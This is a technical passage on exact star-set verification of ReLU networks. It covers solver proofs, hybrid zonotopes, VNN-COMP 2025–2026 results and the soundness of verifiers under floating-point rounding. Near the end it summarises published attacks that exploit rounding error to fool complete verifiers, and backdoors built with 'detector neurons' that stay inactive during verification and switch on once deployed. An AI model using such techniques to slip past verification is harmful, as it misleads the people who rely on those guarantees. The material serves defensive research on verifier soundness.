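Once a program has fixed every neuron as on or off, all these methods face the same question: does any input in I satisfy the pattern's inequalities and produce an unsafe output? In the example, the leaf with all three neurons on asks for a and b between −1 and 1 with

a + b ≥ 0,  a − b ≥ 0,  2a − 1 ≥ 0,  2a − 1 ≥ 1.2.

A star program produces these inequalities directly, since a and b are its coefficients. An SMT or MIP solver usually has extra variables for the neurons' inputs and outputs, so for ACAS Xu it can have 610 unknowns instead of five. At a leaf, however, each extra variable is an affine function of the five inputs, and substituting these functions gives the star's system. Fixing δ leaves only two further conditions, x ≤ u for a neuron that is on and x ≥ l for one that is off, and both are redundant because l and u are valid bounds.

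The proof that a leaf is empty has the same form. Here the last inequality requires 2a ≥ 2.2, while doubling a ≤ 1 gives 2a ≤ 2. By Farkas' lemma, any system of linear inequalities without a solution has such a proof, in which non-negative multiples of the inequalities add up to a false statement. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues use this lemma in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* to check proofs produced by Marabou, Reluplex's successor. A star program could supply such multipliers for each of its leaves.

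Bound propagation reaches the same answer without calling an LP solver. Consider the lower bound of the last neuron's input, 2a − 1, when z1 and z2 are both on. Over the whole box the minimum is −3. But a + b and a − b are non-negative on this branch, so subtracting any non-negative multiples of them can only lower the expression:

2a − 1 ≥ 2a − 1 − β₁(a + b) − β₂(a − b).

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the right-hand side is −1 everywhere, which is the exact minimum. The β in α-β-CROWN refers to such multipliers. At a leaf, the best multipliers give the LP's optimum, although gradient steps may only approximate them.

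Therefore, no method makes the leaves easier in principle. The running time depends on how many leaves a program has to reach and how fast it processes the branches above them.

### What guides the search and what remains afterwards

Exact set propagation can either store every output star or check each one and then discard it, as path enumeration does. The table compares both methods with constraint solving.

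| | Store the whole union | Enumerate and discard | Constraint solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the property guide the search? | No | No, except that a violation can end it | Yes |
| Main contents of memory | All output stars | Stars still waiting | Open subproblems and any learned conflicts |
| Second property on the same inputs | Check the stored stars | Run again | Run again, perhaps with old conflicts |
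| Unsafe inputs returned | All | All, if the search continues | Usually one |
| Plot of the outputs | Yes | Not afterwards | No |

The first row matters most for speed. Exact enumeration always makes six splits on the example network, even for properties that approximation can prove with two or none, because it doesn't use the property until it reaches an output. It also has to split neurons in layer order, since a star can pass through a layer exactly only after every earlier neuron is fixed as active or inactive on that star. A solver can split a neuron in the last layer first and leave earlier ones unsplit. When nnenum adds approximations to path enumeration, it also becomes a branch-and-bound method, using zonotopes and stars to compute the bounds.

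A user can check new properties without another search only if the union of output stars has been stored. Tran and colleagues report that computing the reachable set took 95 percent of the verification time on average, so checking a second property would take about a twentieth of the time of the first run. The stored stars can also be reused for any smaller polytope within the original input set, because the program can add the new input constraints to each star. Keeping every output star takes memory. Reuse has limited value on ACAS Xu, since only the first two of properties 1 to 4 share an input box. A user who knows all the properties in advance can also check them together during a single enumeration, without storing any stars.

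Star programs do not usually learn conflicts. If two neurons in the fourth layer can never be on together, a star program detects this separately in every star that reaches them, whereas a solver that has learned the conflict rules out the combination everywhere at once. The benefit depends on how often the same conflict recurs, and finding a short conflict takes extra computation.

Constraint solvers can also reuse some information from one query in the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* reports that existing verifiers typically discard this information after each run, and proposes recording infeasible combinations of neurons, called conflicts, for reuse in related queries on top of any branch-and-bound verifier. A conflict found while searching for y ≥ 1.2 still holds for y ≥ 1.5, which is harder to reach, but may fail for y ≥ 0.9. A stored union of reachable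 sets can be checked against any of these thresholds.

Bound propagation suits graphics processors (GPUs) better than LP solving does. A GPU is fast when it performs the same operation on many pieces of data, and bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications with the same dimensions for every subproblem, so a program can process many subproblems at once. LPs are harder to batch because stars on different paths have different numbers of constraints, and the simplex method takes a different sequence of steps for each. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV uses a GPU only for its probabilistic mode and runs all its star methods on CPUs.

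### The 2019 timing experiment

Tran and colleagues compared exact stars with Reluplex and the earlier polyhedron method on 17 ACAS Xu instances. Exact stars were on average 18.9 times faster than Reluplex and more than 70 times faster than polyhedra. Both set-based methods used 90 cores, while Reluplex does not use parallel computing. The runs for property 3 on network 2-8 show how much of the advantage came from the hardware:

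| Program | Cores | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 653 |
| Exact stars | 1 | 790 |
| Exact stars | 10 | 80 |
| Exact stars | 90 | 31 |

On one core, exact stars were slower than Reluplex. Ten cores made them almost ten times faster, but going from ten cores to 90 made them only another 2.6 times faster. With 90 cores, the star method used about 2,800 core-seconds, more than four times what Reluplex needed. The parallel speedup is still useful to someone who has the cores, because independent stars are easy to distribute, but it does not show that exact stars require less computation.

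The ratios also varied widely around the average. The ratio was 61.8 for property 2 on network 5-1, but only 4 for property 1 on network 1-1, which was the slowest instance for both programs. Over all 17 instances, Reluplex took 15,194 seconds and exact stars took 1,970, a ratio of 7.7.

The polyhedron method reached its one-hour limit on seven of the 17 instances. The average speedup of 70 was evidently calculated as if most of these runs had finished after an hour, so it understates the difference. On the ten instances that the polyhedron method finished, stars were about 50 times faster. Both methods used the same number of cores, unlike in the comparison with Reluplex, so this result is good evidence that stars are the better representation.

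Both exact methods verified all 17 properties, so the experiment included no violated properties, for which a solver can stop as soon as it finds one counterexample. It also used the original Reluplex from 2017. In the 2020 tests on a laptop, nnenum's exact mode solved more ACAS Xu instances than Marabou or Neurify, though Neurify was much faster on property 1.

Tran and colleagues' program achieved its largest speedup over Reluplex with an approximate method, which approximates ReLUs with triangles and keeps a single star per layer. Using only one core, this method was on average 118 times faster than Reluplex, but it left three of the 17 instances undecided.

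### Hybrid zonotopes

Hybrid zonotopes store the whole union without listing its pieces. Each neuron has a binary coefficient that is −1 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. Each choice of values for these coefficients gives one constrained zonotope, possibly empty, so 300 binary coefficients can describe up to 2³⁰⁰ pieces.

*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* builds the graph of a single ReLU from parallelograms. For z1, whose input lies between −2 and 2, the first parallelogram has corners (−2, 0), (0, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2). The graph of the ReLU runs along two of its sides. A second parallelogram of the same shape has a binary coefficient that moves it between two positions:

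- At −1, it touches the first parallelogram only along the side from (−2, 0) to (0, 0), where the neuron is off.
- At 1, it touches the first only along the side from (0, 0) to (2, 2), where the neuron is on.

The intersection of the two sets is therefore exactly the graph. Each parallelogram has two ordinary coefficients. Two equations make a point in one coincide with a point in the other, and a third connects the neuron's input to the previous layer. These are the coefficients and equations counted earlier.

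A hybrid zonotope is in effect a mixed-integer program written as a set. If the binary coefficient can take any value between −1 and 1, the second parallelogram slides from one position to the other, and the points it shares with the first parallelogram along the way fill the same triangle as before.

A hybrid zonotope for a whole network describes its input–output pairs over a large box. To find the outputs for a particular input set, the program intersects the zonotope with that set, so it doesn't have to rebuild the network's description when the input set changes. This reuse saves only the easy part of the work, because the program still has to search through the on/off choices for each question. With a stored union of stars, the program has already separated the pieces, so it can answer a new question by solving one LP per star. The paper contrasts hybrid zonotopes' linear growth in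 size with the exponential growth of star sets, but this comparison leaves out the search that hybrid zonotopes still require.

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verifier that supports hybrid zonotopes, but reports that they currently work only on small networks because the mixed-integer problems are hard to solve.

The speed of these searches depends partly on how tight the set remains when its binary coefficients can take fractional values. Glunt, Robbins and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes*, call a description sharp if this relaxation equals the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the pieces. The description of a single neuron is sharp because the triangle is the convex hull of one ReLU's graph, but a network built from sharp neurons may not be sharp. In the example, relaxing all three binary coefficients allows outputs up to 2,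 while the convex hull of the true outputs ends at 1. Glunt and colleagues give a procedure that makes a description sharp and use it to find the convex hull of a level set of a ReLU network.

*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) gives an earlier construction of sharp reachable sets for systems with ReLU controllers. It appears to combine separate constrained zonotopes, and if so, the program still has to find those zonotopes first.

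Most applications of hybrid zonotopes are in control, where a network acts on the same system repeatedly. The number of exact stars can multiply at every step, while the hybrid zonotope remains a single set whose description grows. A controller with 20 ReLUs adds 20 binary coefficients per step, or 1,000 after 50 steps. *pyspect* (2025), which presents a toolbox for reachability analysis, notes that this growth can slow down later uses of the set and mentions pruning redundant generators as one remedy. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to recurrent networks.

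### The 2026 competition

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 tested 13 tools on 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total. A benchmark needed votes from at least half of the participants to enter this track. Each team chose one of three equally priced cloud machines. One had 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two each had fewer cores and a GPU.

Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and scored nothing for a timeout or "unknown". If two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. Tools got no bonus for finishing before the time limit, which was 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu instance. The organizers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, for a maximum total of 2,400.

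This scoring favors tools that support many kinds of network, so the table lists the ACAS Xu results separately. Of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, the property holds in 139 and is violated in 47.

| Tool | Place | Total score | ACAS Xu proved | ACAS Xu violations found | ACAS Xu score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 139 | 47 | 100.0 |
| vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 139 | 47 | 100.0 |
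| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 139 | 47 | 100.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 139 | 44 | 98.4 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 130 | 47 | 95.2 |
| CORA | 6 | 1,055.5 | 137 | 47 | 98.9 |
| n2v | 8 | 984.5 | 80 | 38 | 63.4 |
| nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 139 | 44 | 90.3 |

nnenum came eleventh overall but proved every ACAS Xu property that holds. One penalized answer lowered its score there from 98.4 to 90.3. The organizers credit it with entering 13 benchmarks, one more than its team lists. Another 54 penalties, on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, removed about 75 points from its total.

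The leading tools now solve about the same number of ACAS Xu instances, but their running times differ. The first 45 instances in the organizers' list appear to be property 1 on the 45 networks. On these, vibecheck took 3.3 to 5.4 seconds per instance, nnenum took 1 to 77.5 seconds with a median of 5, and NNV took at least 19 seconds and timed out once. nnenum's long times fit the earlier observation that this property's large input box contains many linear regions.

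Other benchmarks with few inputs show more clearly where star-based tools fall behind. The next table lists how many properties each tool proved. α-β-CROWN and vibecheck share a column because they proved the same number on each of the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | nnenum | NNV | n2v | α-β-CROWN and vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 130 | 80 | 139 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 59 | 59 | 53 | 59 |
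| Cersyve (safety certificates) | 2–6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| TLL (lattice networks) | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| SafeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 30 | 262 | 254 | 161 | 418 |
| SAT ReLU (logic formulas) | 2–100 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Having few inputs is evidently not enough for the star-based tools to succeed. They prove all or nearly all of the LinearizeNN queries, each of which covers the region of one local linear model. The TLL networks have only two inputs, but the input set is the whole square [−2, 2]², and the networks can be very large. Cersyve requires a proof over the system's entire bounded state space. These input sets probably contain too many pieces to enumerate within the time limit.

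In SAT ReLU, an extreme case, each network encodes a random 3-SAT formula in a single hidden layer, much like the NP-hardness proof, and the input box covers the full range of every variable. A method that lists the pieces has to work through a vast number of them. NeuralSAT proved all 50 properties, as one might expect from a solver that learns from conflicts. Bright, a GPU-based branch-and-bound tool whose description doesn't mention conflict learning, also proved all 50, so using the property to guide the search may be enough.

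None of these results measures exact star propagation alone, because nnenum and NNV both usually try approximations first. Comparing whole tools, Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best performers, as in the previous year, combined linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

### vibecheck

The runner-up, vibecheck, came from the group that maintains nnenum. Its developers used Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. Bak described its development in *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*, published in July 2026.

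Alongside star sets, the program uses the same kind of slope optimization as α-β-CROWN. Its developers describe its GPU-based branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new".

vibecheck solved 3,108 instances in the regular track, compared with 3,164 for α-β-CROWN and 1,378 for nnenum. It had the best score, alone or tied, on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. Its lowest scores were 55.5 on vision transformers and 61.1 on traffic-sign networks. Both benchmarks contain operations other than ReLU, for which exact star propagation would need further splits or would not work at all.

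The gap between vibecheck and nnenum shows that a group with long experience of star sets did much better once it combined them with its competitors' techniques. The gap does not measure the difference in methods alone, because vibecheck also used a GPU and supported more kinds of network.

vibecheck also received no penalties, which is notable for a verifier written largely by AI. However, a wrong "holds" costs points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. An unsound proof can therefore escape notice when the violation is hard to find.

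## Rounding error and what exact means in practice

The proof that star propagation gives the exact output set assumes real-number arithmetic, but the tools use floating-point numbers. A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits, and the processor rounds any result that needs more. LP solvers add a much larger error because they accept points that violate a constraint by less than a set tolerance, typically around 10⁻⁶. In practice, a tool that implements the exact algorithm therefore computes the output set only up to these errors.

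### How errors enter a run

Rounding error first appears in the basis matrix. In a hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, each entry of WV is a sum of 50 products. A standard bound limits the error of such a sum to about 50 × 2⁻⁵³, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, times the sum of the products' absolute values. The error carries into later layers and can grow there, but after six layers it is usually still far below the LP tolerance.

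Rounding error in the matrix leaves no gap when a star splits, because both halves use the same misplaced hyperplane and together cover the star. Inputs between the true hyperplane and the computed one get the wrong on/off state. Because the ReLU is continuous, the resulting error in the neuron's output is only about as large as the error in its input. A unit step jumps at 0, so the same error can change its output from 0 to 1.

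Rounding error also affects the stability check. If an LP gives a neuron's largest value as 10⁻⁹, the true maximum may or may not be positive. A program that compares the value with a small threshold instead of 0 treats the neuron as always off and never creates the piece where it is on.

The third is the emptiness test. The LP tolerance is mostly safe here because it makes sets slightly larger. An empty star may be kept, which wastes time or produces a false counterexample. But a solver can also wrongly report that a very thin star is empty, and the program then discards real outputs, so Teuber and colleagues confirmed each empty branch with an exact solver.

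### A small piece that disappears

To see how a dropped piece can matter, change the last bias of the example network from −1 to −1.9999999 and multiply the output by 10⁷:

y = 10⁷ · ReLU(z1 + z2 − 1.9999999).

The sum z1 + z2 is at most 2, so the last neuron's input is at most 10⁻⁷. A program with a stability threshold of 10⁻⁶ treats this neuron as off on every star and reports that y is always 0. The true reachable set is [0, 1]. If the specification forbids y ≥ 0.5, the program reports that the property holds, although the input (1, 0) gives y = 1.

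The missing piece is a strip 5 × 10⁻⁸ wide along the edge a = 1 of the input square. About one random input in 80 million violates the property, so sampling would almost certainly miss it.

A weight of 10⁷ is contrived, but seven layers that each multiply by 10 have the same effect. Without the amplification, the missing outputs would be at most 10⁻⁷ and would matter only for a threshold that close to 0. Rounding error matters if the later layers can amplify it beyond the property's safety margin. Property 1 on ACAS Xu network 1-1 has such a wide margin that rounding is very unlikely to change the answer.

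### The deployed network also rounds

Even a perfect reachable set describes a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds its results, often to single precision, which has 24 significant binary digits. Slides from Continental (2026) give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The correct result is 1, which double precision also gives. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the result is 0. If a neuron computes this sum, its exact reachable set contains only 1, but the neuron outputs 0 when deployed in single precision.

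The order of addition also affects the result. In double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³, while (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gives the correct 2⁵³ + 2. CPUs and GPUs often add in different orders, so the same network file can give different outputs on different machines.

This affected the 2025 competition. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. The organizers therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance for counterexamples and one with a small tolerance. Only NNV and nnenum changed rank between the two, swapping fifth and sixth place.

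Trained networks rarely contain numbers as large as 2⁵³. For a sum of 50 products in single precision, the earlier bound on rounding error is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ times the sum of the products' absolute values. An error of that size matters only when an output lies very close to the threshold, but an attacker can make that happen.

### Attacks on complete verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates the network into a mixed-integer program for Gurobi. They trained image classifiers to resist small perturbations, then searched for images that MIPVerify wrongly declared safe:

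1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just proves that no allowed perturbation changes its class. At this point, lowering the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ or less makes the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the perturbed image on which the correct class wins by the smallest margin.
3. Add random noise of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that image, and repeat up to 1,000 times in search of a misclassification.

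The last step works because rounding makes the network's scores fluctuate. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by at most 10⁻⁶, the scores jumped irregularly even though no ReLU switched on or off. Once the margin is smaller than these jumps, some of the noisy images cross the decision boundary. The attack found misclassified images for each of five PyTorch convolution implementations, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. Each implementation needed its own search because its rounding errors differ from the others'.

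These results show that the verifier's guarantee fails against someone who can choose the input. They do not measure how often a proof about an ordinary image is wrong, because the attacker chose images with almost no margin. Jia and Rinard also considered attackers who supply the network, and designed weights that fooled CROWN, an incomplete verifier whose bounds α-β-CROWN builds on.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues took this second route against a complete verifier, using a method for hiding a backdoor in an existing network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) combines that method with "detector neurons", whose output depends on the number format or the order of addition. A detector with constant inputs of 1 and weights 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ would output 1 in double precision and 0 in single. The backdoor can therefore stay inactive during verification and switch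 on in the deployed network. This is a threat to anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier, but much less so to someone who trained the network themselves.

### Rounding outward

A verifier can account for rounding error by storing an interval for each number and rounding its lower end down and its upper end up. The interval then always contains the true value. A verifier could do the same for star sets by adding a small error term to each coordinate. The computed set would be sound but slightly too large, so it would no longer be exact.

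An interval computed with outward rounding can miss the deployed network's output if the network adds the same terms in a different order. In double precision, every step of (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ is exact, so the interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2, but 1 + (1 + 2⁵³) rounds to 2⁵³. For n terms, a margin that covers every order is about (n − 1) × 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of their absolute values. In this example the margin is about 2, and the two results differ by 2.

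Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, tested outward rounding on nine instances of the SAT ReLU benchmark, which encodes logic formulas. They set a five-minute limit and switched off the quick searches for counterexamples that most tools run first.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT on a CPU, with outward rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
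| PyRAT on a GPU, without it | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| JET, their own tool, with outward rounding | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| α-β-CROWN on a CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α-β-CROWN on a GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |

All the wrong answers were claims that a violated property holds. Tsao and Talbot attribute these errors to rounding, which is plausible because even a tiny numerical error can change the answer on SAT ReLU. Each violating input is a corner of the input box where the second output must be at most 0, so pushing that output even slightly above 0 hides the violation. They did not repeat the runs in higher precision, so they have not ruled out ordinary bugs.

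The reported explanation for PyRAT's slowness on the CPU is frequent switching between rounding modes. The test doesn't isolate the effect of this switching, because the version without outward rounding ran on a GPU. JET supports outward rounding on both CPUs and GPUs, but it proved none of the properties that hold.

Tsao and Talbot also show that Gurobi's solution to a system of equations with sines and cosines lies outside intervals guaranteed to contain a true solution. The solution is outside them by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, far less than the usual LP tolerance. The example confirms that Gurobi gives no guarantee, but it is only weak evidence of how reliable Gurobi is on the linear problems that star sets produce.

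### Checking answers exactly

Computing with exact fractions avoids rounding. Every floating-point weight is a fraction, so a program could compute c and V exactly, but each layer adds at least about 24 binary digits to their entries when the weights are in single precision. Exact LP solving takes longer. In 2020, Jia and Rinard wrote that exact and conservative mixed-integer solvers had limited performance and had not yet been applied to neural networks.

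It is often enough to solve the LP in floating point and check only the proof with fractions. Consider the leaf of the example network where a violation requires 2a ≥ 2.2 although a ≤ 1. The correct proof doubles the second inequality. Suppose the solver returns the multiplier 1.9999999 instead of 2. Subtracting the multiplied inequality from the first gives

0.0000001a ≥ 0.2000001.

Since a is at most 1, the left side is at most 0.0000001, so this is still a contradiction. The proof is therefore valid even though the multiplier is slightly wrong, and checking it takes only a few exact operations. Desmartin and colleagues' checker for Marabou's proofs uses exact arithmetic in this way. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is to require such proofs from every tool. For star sets, a complete proof would also have to show that the pieces cover the whole input set.

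These checks apply to the network in real arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic by using quantized networks, which compute with integers. Integer sums are the same in any order, provided they don't overflow. But rounding a neuron's output to eight bits gives it up to 256 possible values, so exact propagation might have to split a star into hundreds of pieces, whereas a ReLU splits it into at most two.

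### Counterexamples and known answers

Running the network once on the input is enough to check a reported violation. This catches false counterexamples but not false proofs. Searching for counterexamples first can also hide an unsound proof method. In the 2025 competition, for example, α-β-CROWN searched for violations first on SAT ReLU and gave no wrong answers.

Benchmarks with known answers test the proofs more directly. SAT ReLU is one such benchmark, with 50 violated properties and 50 that hold. In 2026 nnenum answered 31 of the 100 and NNV answered 50, and neither received a penalty. This is weak evidence about their proofs, because only three of those 81 answers were proofs.

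The instances in *SoundnessBench* (2024) contain planted counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. The 2026 competition used 60 instances inspired by this work. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on them and α-β-CROWN received one, although the α-β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark. PyRAT and vibecheck received none, and nnenum did not enter this benchmark.

### The 2026 rules and nnenum's 58 penalties

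Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by a small amount. This could make two opposite answers correct, because a property may hold on the original input set but fail on a slightly larger one. In 2026 the organizers checked inputs with no tolerance and ran every counterexample in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. The result depended on the output:

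- If the output met the definition of a violation exactly, the answer was correct and could be used to penalize tools that had reported a proof.
- If it missed by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but the answer could not be used against other tools.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this does not settle borderline cases, because ONNX Runtime also rounds. In principle, the rules could penalize a proof that is correct in real arithmetic if rounding pushed the reference run across the threshold.

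The results list 58 answers from nnenum under "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE means counterexample:

| Benchmark | Proofs accepted | Violations accepted | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | 262 | 579 | 54 |
| MalBeWare (malware classifiers) | 79 | 8 | 2 |
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 44 | 1 |
| Cersyve | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The count does not separate rounding errors from software bugs or badly formatted counterexamples. The ACAS Xu penalty was on a violated property, so nnenum either wrongly reported a proof or supplied an invalid counterexample. Output errors of up to 10⁻⁴ can't explain the penalties for invalid counterexamples, because the rules allow them. But the rules reject an input that is outside the box by even 10⁻⁹, and an LP solver's tolerance permits such inputs.

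NeuralSAT, which also uses an LP solver, received 86 of its 94 penalties on SafeNLP, which fits the same explanation but does not prove it. Penalty totals can be misleading. Agate, a new tool, received 955 penalties, and its developer attributes some of them to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

The organizers have published each tool's results, so the first step would be to look up nnenum's answer in each of the 58 cases. If it reported a violation, one can measure how far the input lies outside the box and check whether the violation remains after moving the input back inside. If it reported a proof, one can follow a known counterexample through the search to find the star that should have contained it, then repeat that step in exact arithmetic. If the star no longer disappears, rounding or a tolerance caused the error; otherwise, the program has a bug.
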